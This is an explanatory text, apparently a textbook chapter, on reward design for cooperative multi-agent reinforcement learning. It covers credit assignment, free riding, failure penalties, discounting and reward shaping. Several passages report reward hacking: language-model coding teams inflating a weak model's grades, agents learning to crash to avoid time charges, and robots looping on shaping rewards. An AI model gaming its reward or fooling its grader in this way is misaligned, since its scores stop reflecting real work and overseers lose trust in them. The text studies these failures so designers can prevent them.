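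Both versions worked with one or two robots but failed in larger teams. In test runs, four robots with the shared reward often got stuck in the tunnel, although a jam meant fewer future deliveries for all of them. The shared reward gave them a reason to avoid jams but no information about what the others were about to do.

The researchers then added a map of virtual pheromones, which recorded where robots had recently been and whether they were carrying anything. They also trained robots one at a time, adding each newcomer to a team already trained on the task. The table compares completed trips per episode for this method and for robots that learned independently.

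| Number of robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| Full method | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |

With the full method, four robots were enough to get almost everything out of the tunnel, and adding four more didn't increase the total. The larger teams coped by dividing the work unequally. In one run with five robots, two stayed idle while the other three fetched pellets.

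The two idle robots helped the team by staying out of the tunnel, though they might look like free riders because they collected a shared reward without making deliveries. Under the individual reward, they would have earned nothing for staying out and would have had a reason to go in. Among the independent learners, the total fell from 99 trips with three robots to 73 with four, so the fourth robot's contribution was about −26 trips. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers trained the two teams separately. A rule that rewards individual deliveries would still have rewarded the fourth robot for every pellet it brought home.

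### Paying for the difference an agent makes

The same problem arises when agents have to spread out. Suppose a team has two agents and two sites, one worth 10 points and the other worth 4. Each site counts once, however many agents visit it. The best result is 14 points, with one agent at each site.

If one agent is already going to the first site, what should the other do?

| Rule | Second agent joins at the 10-point site | Second agent goes to the 4-point site |
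|---|---|---|
| Split each site's value among its visitors | 5 | 4 |
| Pay each visitor the site's full value | 10 | 4 |
| Pay each agent the team's total | 10 | 14 |
| Pay each agent its marginal contribution | 0 | 4 |

Under equal splitting, both agents go to the first site and the team scores 10. An agent at the second site would always gain by moving, since half of 10 is more than the 4 points available there. Giving each visitor the full value makes the first site even more attractive. Rewarding marginal contribution sends the second agent to the second site, because the first agent already earns the team the 10 points.

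Giving both agents the team's total as their reward also creates the right incentives in this small example. Shared reward works less well in larger teams, where an agent has to detect the effect of its own choice in a total that depends on everyone.

The difference reward keeps the incentives of the shared reward while removing most of that noise. For agent $i$, it is

$$D_i = E - E_{-i}$$

where $E$ is the team's event score and $E_{-i}$ is the score the team would have had without agent $i$, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. Nothing that agent $i$ does can change $E_{-i}$. If it switches to another action, its difference reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's score, and an agent that raises its own reward also raises the team's.

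Suppose eight robots make deliveries independently, and each robot's count has the same variance from run to run. A robot's difference reward subtracts the other seven robots' deliveries from the team's total, leaving only its own count. The shared reward is the whole total, so it has eight times the variance of the difference reward. This may help explain why the difference reward beat the shared reward in the rover experiment described earlier.

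The method requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can run the scoring rule again with the agent removed, but real robots can't observe a run that never took place. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, which applies the method to foraging, derives upper and lower bounds from different assumptions about what the robot's absence would have changed. In its experiments with real and simulated robots, diverse behaviour helped the swarm. This differs from Balch's result, but the two studies used different rewards. Diversity is more likely to be useful when it comes from robots responding to their own effect on the team than from misplaced credit.

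### Why three hunters can earn nothing for a capture

The difference reward has a blind spot when an event needs several agents. Suppose a capture is worth 1 point and needs two hunters.

| Hunters at the prey | Team score | Each hunter's difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

If three hunters make a capture that needs only two, removing any one of them would not prevent it, so each hunter's difference reward is zero even though the team scored. If travel carries even a small penalty, each has an incentive to go elsewhere. One can leave without harm, but if two leave at once, the capture fails.

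A lone hunter also gets zero, because the team scores nothing with or without it. The difference reward therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem that an agent can learn only if the others are already in place.

In 2016, Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues proposed a method called D++ for these tightly coupled tasks, and recent work on credit such as *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) still cites it. Instead of removing the agent, D++ imagines extra copies of it. It adds them one at a time until the team's score changes, then divides the improvement by the number of copies:

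$$D^{++}_i = \frac{E_{+m\text{ copies of }i} - E}{m}$$

If a target needs six rovers and only one is there, five copies of it would complete the event, so it earns 1/5, or 0.2. With three present, each needs three copies and earns 0.33. With five present, each earns 1. The reward rises as the group gets closer to the threshold, so a rover can learn to go to the target before the team has ever observed the target. Once there are enough real rovers to complete the event, the method goes back to the ordinary difference reward.

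The imagined partners also create a risk. When an event needs only two hunters, a lone hunter needs just one imagined copy, so D++ gives it the full 1 point. Two hunters could then wait beside different prey and earn 1 point each without catching anything, the same reward they would each get for joining up and making a capture. This is inferred from the formula for a simple yes-or-no event, not from a reported failure. A designer using D++ should still check that captures rise along with the training reward.

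D++ also gives zero to each of the three hunters that made the capture together, because adding copies of a hunter wouldn't change the score. One solution is to pay each hunter its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution across every order in which the three could have arrived. The second hunter to arrive completes the capture, and each hunter is second in a third of the possible orders, so each earns one-third of a point. Unlike difference rewards, Shapley values always add up to the team's score.

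Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require considering every possible subgroup of agents. A team of twelve has 4,096 subgroups, while a difference reward needs only twelve comparisons. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which applies difference rewards to teams of language models, gives the amount of computation as its reason for removing one agent at a time instead of using Shapley values.

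### Free riding and team spirit

Free riding means collecting a share of the team's reward without helping to earn it. A shared reward makes this possible, but whether an agent gains by free riding depends on which agents bear the costs.

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point to a team of ten, and the trip uses fuel worth 0.2. The trip leaves the team 0.8 better off.

| Who gets the reward | Who pays for fuel | Gain to an agent that makes the trip |
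|---|---|---|
| The agent that delivers | The agent that delivers | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| All ten, split equally | The agent that delivers | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| All ten, split equally | All ten, split equally | 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 |

In the second row, no agent should make a delivery, although each delivery would benefit the team. Sharing the fuel cost as well as the reward removes this conflict. A designer who shares the points for an event but charges each agent for its own movement may unintentionally encourage free riding.

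Agents can also become inactive when all rewards are pooled. If one agent has already learned to make deliveries, the others receive reward while doing nothing useful, and the learning algorithm may reinforce this behaviour. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. It happens because the algorithm has poor information about which agent caused the reward, so it can occur even when every agent would receive more reward by helping.

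Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested mixtures of individual and shared rewards in nine games by having agents exchange part of what they earn. The sharing ratio is the value to an agent of a teammate's point relative to one of its own. A ratio of 0 gives an individual reward, and a ratio of 1 gives a common reward. The table shows average returns in five of the games.

| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
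|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Agents did badly in all five games when rewards were purely individual. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and the cleaners get nothing for cleaning. With individual rewards, the return was zero. But a fully common reward gave only slightly more than half the return that a ratio of 0.5 gave. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lazy agent problem and to agents struggling to tell which actions earned the reward. The results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio that gives the highest return is uncertain.

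Coop Mining is closer to a threshold event, since an agent can mine iron alone, but gold requires several agents and gives each of them a larger reward. A ratio of 0.25 was enough for a nearly optimal result. In Gift Refinement, an agent can give away a token that becomes more valuable to the recipient, and only a fully common reward worked well. An agent that favours its own reward even slightly has a reason to keep its tokens or accept gifts without returning them. The right amount of sharing thus depends on how much an agent must give up for its teammates.

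OpenAI used a changing mixture for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. It called the weight on the team's reward "team spirit". With team spirit $\tau$, agent $i$ receives

$$r'_i = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average over the team. OpenAI kept $\tau$ low at the start, when an agent's own reward gives it clearer feedback on basic skills, and raised it later so that the agents would play for the team.

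This weight isn't on the same scale as the sharing ratio. With five agents and $\tau = 0.5$, an agent's own point is worth 0.6 to it and a teammate's point is worth 0.1, because the average includes the agent's own reward. That corresponds to a sharing ratio of one-sixth. A ratio of one-half would require $\tau$ to be about 0.83. A designer who uses a sharing ratio as the value of $\tau$ could therefore end up with far less sharing than intended.

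### Inactive members of language-model teams

Teams of language models can have the same problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. One plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both agents use the same model with different instructions. After the final answer, the training method gives every turn in the conversation the same reward.

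To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model's attention and recorded how much the predicted next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the second agent, which was supposed to carry out the steps, had much less. It often copied or summarised the plan, and sometimes returned a blank message, while the planner did nearly all the reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent with training. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6 per cent but didn't restore the second agent's influence.

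Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short conversation's turns three times as strongly. Conversations with an inactive agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them.

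This explanation works for correct answers. The researchers also say that a short conversation gets a smaller penalty than a long one when both fail. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger too. The bias towards inactivity should therefore be strongest when the team is already getting many answers right.

Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so the shared reward itself may also contribute. It gives a blank message the same credit as the message that solved the problem. The researchers' fuller solution adds a reward for a message's influence on the next one, averaged over similar messages in other conversations. A confident mistake can also influence the next message, so they combine this reward with one for the final answer.

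*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* compares the joint outcome with the outcome when one agent is missing, as the difference reward does. If the planner can solve a problem without its partner, the partner gets no credit for a blank message. But if either agent could solve the problem alone, removing one changes nothing, and both get zero for a correct answer. This is the three-hunter problem again, and it may be common in teams made up of copies of one capable model.

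An agent may also hold back because a useful action lowers its own payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) considers agents that can give up some payoff to query for information and then pass it on. Its method replays matched situations with and without the query and gives credit for the difference, minus the payoff given up. The method uses this credit to choose better prompts and does not change the agents' payoffs in the game.

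How the reward is divided can also affect whether a team exploits a flawed score. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project that has not been peer reviewed, trained teams of three language-model agents to write code. A smaller model read their discussion and code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which served as the reward. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked. The table gives results on 50 problems not used in training, averaged over five runs.

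| Reward to each agent | Share of problems solved | Score from the smaller model | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's full score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| The change in score due to that agent | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| A separate grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Teams whose agents were each credited for their own effect on the score solved the most problems and had almost no excess score. This is somewhat surprising, because an agent that fooled the smaller model would also change the score that model gave. One possible reason is that Park calculated the effect by replacing an agent's contribution with another sample from the same agent. If the agent always writes reassuring remarks, the replacement will contain them too, so their effect cancels out, which is less likely to happen with a correct fix to the code.

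Park reports little free riding, based on a test in which replacing one trained agent with the untrained model hardly changed the score. But the score would also stay the same if the trained agent had been contributing nothing. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing the agent entirely and measuring how many problems the other two still solved.

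## Setting the size of rewards, penalties and time costs

Even agents that would get full credit for an event may not attempt it if the penalty for failure is too large. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, designed a hunting task in which one number sets this penalty. Eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still or, if it is next to a prey, choose "catch". When two agents beside the same prey choose "catch" in the same step, the team earns 10 points, and the prey and both hunters leave the grid. When only one agent chooses it, the prey stays and the team receives the failure penalty, a negative reward for an attempt that doesn't complete the event.

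Each capture uses up two hunters, so a team can make at most four captures and earn 40 points. Other researchers have since reused the task with penalties as high as 5.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose two hunters stand beside the same prey. Let $q$ be the chance that the partner chooses "catch" in this step, and let $c$ be the size of the penalty. If the penalty falls only on the hunter that tried, holding back is worth 0 and trying is worth

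$$10q - c(1-q)$$

This is positive when

$$q > \frac{c}{10+c}$$

With a penalty of 2, the partner must try with a probability above 2/12, or one-sixth.

The condition is slightly easier to meet if a failed attempt penalises both hunters. A hunter that holds back then loses $c$ whenever its partner tries alone, so holding back is worth $-cq$ on average and the condition becomes $q > c/(10+2c)$.

| Penalty | Chance needed if only the hunter that tried pays | Chance needed if both pay |
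|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

An untrained partner that picks among six actions at random chooses "catch" one time in six. At a penalty of 2, a hunter penalised for its own failures therefore averages zero points per attempt, even when both hunters are in place. Under the original rules, an agent can't move into the prey's square, so the partner has at most five actions and an attempt is worth at least 0.4 of a point on average. But early in training, a hunter beside a prey often has no partner there. If a random partner with five actions is in place only half the time, an attempt loses 0.8 of a point on average.

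### Why the best action can look like the worst

Relative overgeneralisation occurs when an agent misjudges an action by averaging its reward over everything a partner might do. An action that is best with a good partner then looks bad, because the average comes mostly from untrained partners.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the error with a one-step game in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same payoff. The last column, calculated from the paper's payoffs, gives an agent's average payoff when its partner chooses at random.

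| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.3 |
| **Agent chooses B** | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| **Agent chooses C** | −12 | 0 | 7.9 | −1.4 |

The best result is 8, when both agents choose A, but A has the lowest average. When the researchers trained agents on this game with a common method called QMIX, the agents settled on C, which earns 7.9 when both choose it, only 0.1 less than the best result. The hunting task has no alternative that pays nearly as well, so a team that learns to avoid "catch" loses all 40 points.

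The error depends on how an algorithm stores what it has learned. Many algorithms in this field estimate a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. In the simplest version, independent Q-learning, each agent does this alone. A value decomposition network (VDN) trains the agents together but assumes that the team's value is the sum of one value per agent. If a hunter and its partner both explore at random, the best-fitting sum gives "catch" a value that depends on its average result, as compared in the table of penalties above.

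QMIX combines the agents' values more flexibly, but it requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent's actions must therefore keep the same ranking whatever the others do. With a shared penalty of 2, the correct ranking depends on what the partner does. Trying raises the team's reward from −2 to 10 if the partner also tries, but lowers it from 0 to −2 if the partner holds back. QMIX can't represent both outcomes in the same situation, however much data it has.

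Exploration can then make the error permanent, because the agents rarely experience a capture that could correct the estimate. In Huang and colleagues' settings, agents choose every action at random when training begins, and the share of random actions falls to 5 per cent over 500,000 steps. Once "catch" is no longer an agent's preferred action, the agent chooses it only at random, in about one step in 120 by the end. When a hunter's partner chooses "catch" this rarely, even a penalty of 0.1 is enough to give the hunter a negative expected return from trying.

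### What happened as the penalty grew

Böhmer and colleagues found that VDN did as well as their own method, DCG, when there was no penalty. As the penalty rose, VDN's results became erratic from run to run, and at 1.5 it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of exactly 0. These teams had stopped trying, since repeated failed attempts would have made their return negative.

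By the earlier calculation, attempts would be worthwhile at a penalty of 1.5 if random partners were always in place. VDN still failed at that penalty, which suggests that missing partners also mattered, although the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

DCG captured prey reliably at a penalty of 2. It learns a value for each pair of actions that two agents might take, so "we both catch" and "I catch and you don't" have separate estimates. It worked best when every pair of agents had such estimates. When only some pairs did, some runs came close to the maximum and others scored 0. The researchers suggest that in the failed runs, pairs without estimates may have made the early captures.

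Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) compared penalties of 0 and 2 in *PAC*. With no penalty, QMIX reached the highest reward. At a penalty of 2, only their own method, PAC, and WQMIX learned a usable policy among the methods they tested. PAC gives agents extra information during training about which joint actions look best and also encourages exploration. WQMIX is a version of QMIX that gives more weight in training to promising joint actions.

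Most versions of WQMIX also failed under harsher penalties. The table gives Huang and colleagues' average returns over five runs. CW-QMIX and OW-QMIX are two practical versions of WQMIX, and QPLEX and ResQ are other attempts to loosen QMIX's restriction.

| Algorithm | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 0 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| OW-QMIX | 8 | 0 |
| CW-QMIX | 16 | 8 |
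| ResQ | 40 | 0 |
| POW-QMIX | 40 | 40 |

The intermediate averages probably come from a mix of runs that scored 40 and runs that scored 0, not from teams that caught some of the prey. One run at 40 and four at 0 average 8, and two at 40 and three at 0 average 16. That pattern would match the all-or-nothing runs that Böhmer and colleagues saw. A designer who looks only at the average of 16 might try to improve the team's hunting skills, when the problem is that three teams in five never hunt.

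In POW-QMIX, Huang and colleagues' own method, a separate network marks the joint actions that look roughly as good as the team's current choice, or better, and training ignores the rest. Failed lone attempts then no longer count against "catch". The researchers prove that the method finds the best policy if this network's estimates converge, and report that it adds roughly 15 to 20 per cent to training time. Making the same addition to VDN and QPLEX raised their scores from 0 to 40 at both penalties. Giving QMIX a larger network didn't solve the problem.

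QMIX can do well on other tasks. In the same study, it won 98 per cent of test battles on one of the hardest maps in a StarCraft benchmark. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that this benchmark probably doesn't involve relative overgeneralisation, so doing well on it is little evidence of how an algorithm will handle a failure penalty.

In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested policy-gradient methods with different penalties, and also subtracted 0.1 per step for up to 200 steps. Agents that acted on their own observations still learned to capture prey under a penalty, but they learned slowly for a long period and ended below the best result. Feeding every agent's observations into one network was not enough to overcome the penalty, as the team then earned a positive return only when there was no penalty.

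Li and colleagues' method, DICG, which learned how much attention each agent should give each of the others, was the only method that reached the best result quickly and reliably as the penalty rose. With higher penalties, its agents also gave more attention to teammates further away, which the researchers interpret as a response to the greater need to form groups. A failure penalty can thus encourage teamwork in agents that can learn it. Agents that can't typically all crowd into a corner, according to the researchers.

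### Changing the algorithm or the reward

In all four studies, the researchers kept the penalty and looked for an algorithm that could cope with it. But their results show that changing the reward can also work, since VDN needed no improvement when failed attempts carried no penalty.

The right remedy depends on what the penalty represents. If it is there only to discourage pointless attempts, the simplest solution is to reduce or remove it, because a hunter that tries alone already wastes a step. If a failed attempt damages equipment or hurts someone, agents trained without a penalty would learn to attempt too often, so the designer needs a better algorithm instead.

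Raising the reward can have the same effect as lowering the penalty, because the condition depends only on their ratio. A capture worth 20 with a penalty of 2 requires the same confidence in the partner as a capture worth 10 with a penalty of 1. Multiplying every amount by the same factor changes none of the comparisons.

A compromise would be to train with a small penalty and raise it once the team captures prey reliably. If the partner joins nine times in ten, an attempt earns 8.5 points on average even with a penalty of 5. This suggestion is based on arithmetic, not on results from the hunting studies, but it resembles the training described earlier in which rovers faced a rising threshold.

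Better information about when an attempt will fail can also help. In a second task from Böhmer and colleagues, one agent can catch a prey alone, but at each step a coin toss decides whether a catch earns 1 point or loses 1. An indicator in one corner of the map shows the current result. An agent that can't see it gains nothing on average from a catch. Most methods could at best learn to drive prey into the indicator's corner, while DCG could leave one agent there to inform the others. But DCG's agents have to exchange messages while they act, which some teams can't do. POW-QMIX's agents act independently once training ends.

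Huang and colleagues also tested a task in which designers would want to keep the penalty. Several cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and the team earns a positive reward only if every car gets through safely. A collision brings a large penalty for all of them and ends the episode. The cars can avoid the penalty by never entering the junction. POW-QMIX succeeded in 92 per cent of runs, compared with 43 per cent for CW-QMIX, which became too cautious, and 28 per cent for QMIX.

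### What a charge for time does

A penalty for each step, which a designer might use to get the cars moving, affects behaviour only if the agents can do something to end it. If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts 20 points from every policy's score and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

When a capture ends the episode, the charge makes waiting expensive. Suppose one prey remains and a hunter knows that its partner will certainly be ready in 20 steps. It could try now, in case the partner is ready early, and pay a penalty of 2 if it isn't. If each step costs $s$, trying now and waiting only if that fails is better than simply waiting when

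$$q > \frac{2}{2+20s}$$

With a time penalty of 0.1 per step, the hunter should gamble only if the chance of an immediate capture is above 1/2. That threshold falls to 1/6 at 0.5 per step and 1/11 at 1 per step. The time penalty therefore partly offsets the failure penalty, and a designer who sets them separately may not get the level of caution that either was meant to produce.

Unlike the fuel charges discussed earlier, a charge for time doesn't reward an agent for standing still, since the agent pays either way.

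### When crashing is cheaper than continuing

In the junction task, a collision ends the episode, so it would also end any penalty for elapsed time. This can make a collision the best available choice.

Consider an invented hunt that lasts up to 200 steps, with a charge of 0.01 per step. A team that runs out of time has paid 2 points. Running into an obstacle costs 1 point and ends the episode. If the team has a chance $q$ of making a 10-point capture near the end, continuing is better than crashing at once when

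$$10q - 2 > -1, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

A skilled team would easily meet this condition, but an untrained one would not, because hunters moving at random almost never surround a prey. Long before its first capture, an untrained team has many chances to learn that crashing loses fewer points than wandering about, so longer training may only make it crash sooner.

Adding up rewards across a team can make the problem much worse. Suppose each of eight agents incurs the time charge, all eight share the total, and one agent's crash ends the episode for everyone. The time charge for a full episode is now 16 points, but the penalty for a crash is still 1. Even a team that was certain to make a capture in the last step would end with −6 points, so it would score higher by crashing at the start.

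Several changes remove the incentive:

- The designer can make a crash cost more than the largest time charge that it could save.
- The program can charge for the remaining steps when an episode ends early, so that a crash saves nothing.
- The episode can continue after a crash, with the damaged agent unable to move.
- The program can pay less for a late event and charge nothing for time.

SwarmBench's transport score uses the last approach. Giving up earns 0 and escaping late still earns something, so an agent has no reason to quit.

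### How discounting affects joint events

Joint events usually take longer than lone ones because agents have to find each other first. Suppose a hunter can catch a small prey now for 3 points, or join a partner for a capture that gives it 5 points in 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the joint capture is worth

$$5 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 3.70$$

and the hunter should wait. With a factor of 0.95 it is worth only 1.07, and the hunter should take the small prey. The joint capture earns more in both cases, and a designer who looked only at the points would expect the same behaviour.

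| Discount factor | Present value of 5 points in 30 steps | Longest delay worth accepting for 5 points | Points needed to justify a 30-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 9 steps | 14.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.70 | 50 steps | 4.1 |
| 0.999 | 4.85 | 510 steps | 3.1 |

The same calculation determined how long a wolf should wait for its partner in Wolfpack. It suggests that a designer should estimate how long a joint event takes and choose the discount factor accordingly. With a discount factor of 0.95, raising the joint reward above 14 would also work, but it would change every other comparison that involves the reward.

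A high discount factor doesn't encourage joint hunting if lone hunting earns more per step. Suppose small prey keep appearing, and a hunter can catch one every 20 steps for 3 points, or 0.15 points per step. A joint capture that takes 50 steps and earns 5 points yields only 0.10 per step, so a perfectly patient hunter would still hunt alone. Patience can also favour uncooperative behaviour that is rewarded later, as it did in Gathering.

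Discounting also changes time charges. In the invented hunt, 200 charges of 0.01 add up to 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, their total value at the start is only 0.87, less than the 1-point crash penalty, so the agents have no reason to crash. At 0.999 the total is 1.81, and crashing becomes attractive again for a team that rarely makes captures. A designer who raises the discount factor to encourage joint captures could therefore cause crashes without changing any rewards.

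### Choosing the values

Each amount matters only relative to the others, so a designer can set them together by listing the options an agent must choose between.

1. Pick a moment when the agents must act together, and list what one agent could do. The list should include doing nothing, trying alone and ending the episode.
2. For each option, write down every reward and charge the agent would receive and when it would receive them. A shared reward includes what its teammates' actions bring in.
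3. Apply the discount factor that the learning algorithm will use.
4. Work out the totals with an untrained partner and again with a trained one.
5. Adjust the amounts until the intended action comes out best in both cases.

In the invented hunt, a hunter stands beside the last prey with 200 steps left. A capture earns 10 and ends the episode. The hunter loses 2 for a failed attempt, 0.01 for each step and 1 for a crash. Its partner is in place and chooses "catch" 5 per cent of the time if untrained and 90 per cent if trained. For simplicity, the totals are undiscounted, and a hunter whose attempt fails waits until time runs out.

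| Option | Untrained partner | Trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Try to catch the prey | −3.3 | 8.6 |
| Stand still | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Crash | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With a trained partner, the hunter should try, so a designer who checked only the second column would approve the values. With an untrained partner, trying is the worst of the three options and crashing is the best, so the team is unlikely to become trained.

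The designer puts the options in the right order by lowering the failure penalty from 2 to 0.2 and raising the crash penalty from 1 to 3.

| Option | Untrained partner | Trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Try to catch the prey | −1.6 | 8.8 |
| Stand still | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Crash | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Trying is now the best choice from the start, although it still loses points on average until the partner improves. With the low penalty, an attempt beats standing still whenever its chance of success is above about one in 60. If a failed attempt really does 2 points' worth of damage, that threshold is far too low, and the designer should restore the full penalty once captures are common. The first table shows that a trained team would still choose to try under the full penalty at that stage.

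## Adding rewards for steps on the way

Well-chosen reward amounts don't help a team that never completes an event. By the earlier estimate, hunters who move at random would need thousands of episodes to surround a prey in the open. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward for steps that usually come before the event, such as picking up an item or getting close to the prey. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list examples from the early 1990s, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard and a group of mobile robots that earned intermediate rewards while learning to forage.

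These rewards give an untrained team something to learn from, but the step is usually much easier than the event. If agents can repeat the step without completing the event, they may earn more reward by repeating it than by finishing.

### When the step becomes the goal

The standard warning comes from robot soccer, as described in lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The natural reward is for scoring goals, and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. The loop check described earlier would catch this, because the ball and the robot return to the same positions after every touch.

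A bicycle simulation from 1998 failed in a similar way. The agent had to ride to a distant goal and earned a reward for moving towards it. It learned to ride in circles, earning the reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal. Riding away on the other half didn't cancel that reward.

Groups can also get stuck at an intermediate step without any loop. De Souza, Newbury and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pursuers to catch an evader that could move up to twice as fast as they could. Chasing it directly seldom works, so they wanted the pursuers to approach from different sides. They measured this with a formation score:

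$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\hat{d}_{0T}\cdot\hat{d}_{iT} + 1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pursuers, $\hat{d}_{iT}$ is the direction from pursuer $i$ to the target, and pursuer 0 is the closest to the target. Lower scores are better. A pursuer approaching from the same side as the closest one adds 2 to the sum, one at a right angle adds 1, and one on the opposite side adds 0.

In early experiments, pursuers trained on this score alone took up good formations but didn't try to capture the evader, because the formula includes directions but not distances. Three pursuers spread around the evader at 300 pixels score the same as three that are about to close in.

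The researchers fixed this by adding distance. Until the capture, each pursuer loses

$$0.1\,q + 0.002\,d$$

per step, where $d$ is its own distance from the evader in pixels. The worst possible formation costs 0.2 per step, as much as being 100 pixels away. Far from the evader, a pursuer therefore gains most by approaching, and close to it the formation matters more. In tests with three pursuers, adding the formation score to the reward led to slightly more captures and made successful captures quicker.

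The formula also scores a pincer better than a ring, which the paper doesn't discuss. If three pursuers are evenly spaced around the evader, the two that aren't closest add 0.5 each. If both of them stand directly opposite the closest one, they add 0, which is a better score. Trained teams of three did often split into two groups and block opposite directions, but they also used the arena wall to trap the evader, so the formula may not be the main reason.

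Such a scheme can easily go wrong, as with the reward for the capture. De Souza and colleagues say that the pursuer that makes the capture should earn more than its helpers, but their listed settings give 10 to the captor and 100 to each helper. This is probably an error in the text. If the program used those values, every pursuer would do best by letting a teammate make the capture.

### Taking the reward back when the step is undone

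Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show that several well-known shaping failures have a common cause, and give a form of shaping reward that avoids it. The designer first assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

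$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state earns a reward, and moving back costs as much as the agent gained, apart from discounting.

To see what this does to the agent's return, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

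When the extra rewards are added up, the potential of each state along the way cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. A loop begins and ends in the same state, so without discounting its extra rewards add up to zero.

If every episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the extra rewards always total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best under the event score is still best. Ng and colleagues also prove that if a shaping reward can't be written in this form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best.

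Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points, and the designer gives a robot a potential of 5 while it carries an item and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the robot gains 5 points when it picks up an item and loses 5 when it puts the item down. The table compares this with a reward of 5 for each pick-up and no penalty for putting the item down.

| What the robot does | Event score | Pick-up earns 5, no charge | Pick-up earns 5, putting down costs 5 |
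|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up an item and puts it back | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Picks up an item and delivers it | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Is still holding an item when time runs out | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without the charge, a robot that lifts and drops an item every 2 steps earns 2.5 per step. If a real delivery takes 20 steps, a robot that makes deliveries earns 0.75 per step, so the robot maximizes its reward by never delivering anything. With the charge, lifting and dropping earns nothing and a delivery earns 0.5 per step, as it would without shaping.

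The charge applies at the nest too, even though the robot is supposed to put items down there. Waiving it there would not let the robot collect reward in a loop, because a delivered item is gone, but each delivery would earn 15 instead of 10. If the robot could spend the same time on a repair worth 12, the repair would have the higher event score but the delivery would have the higher training reward.

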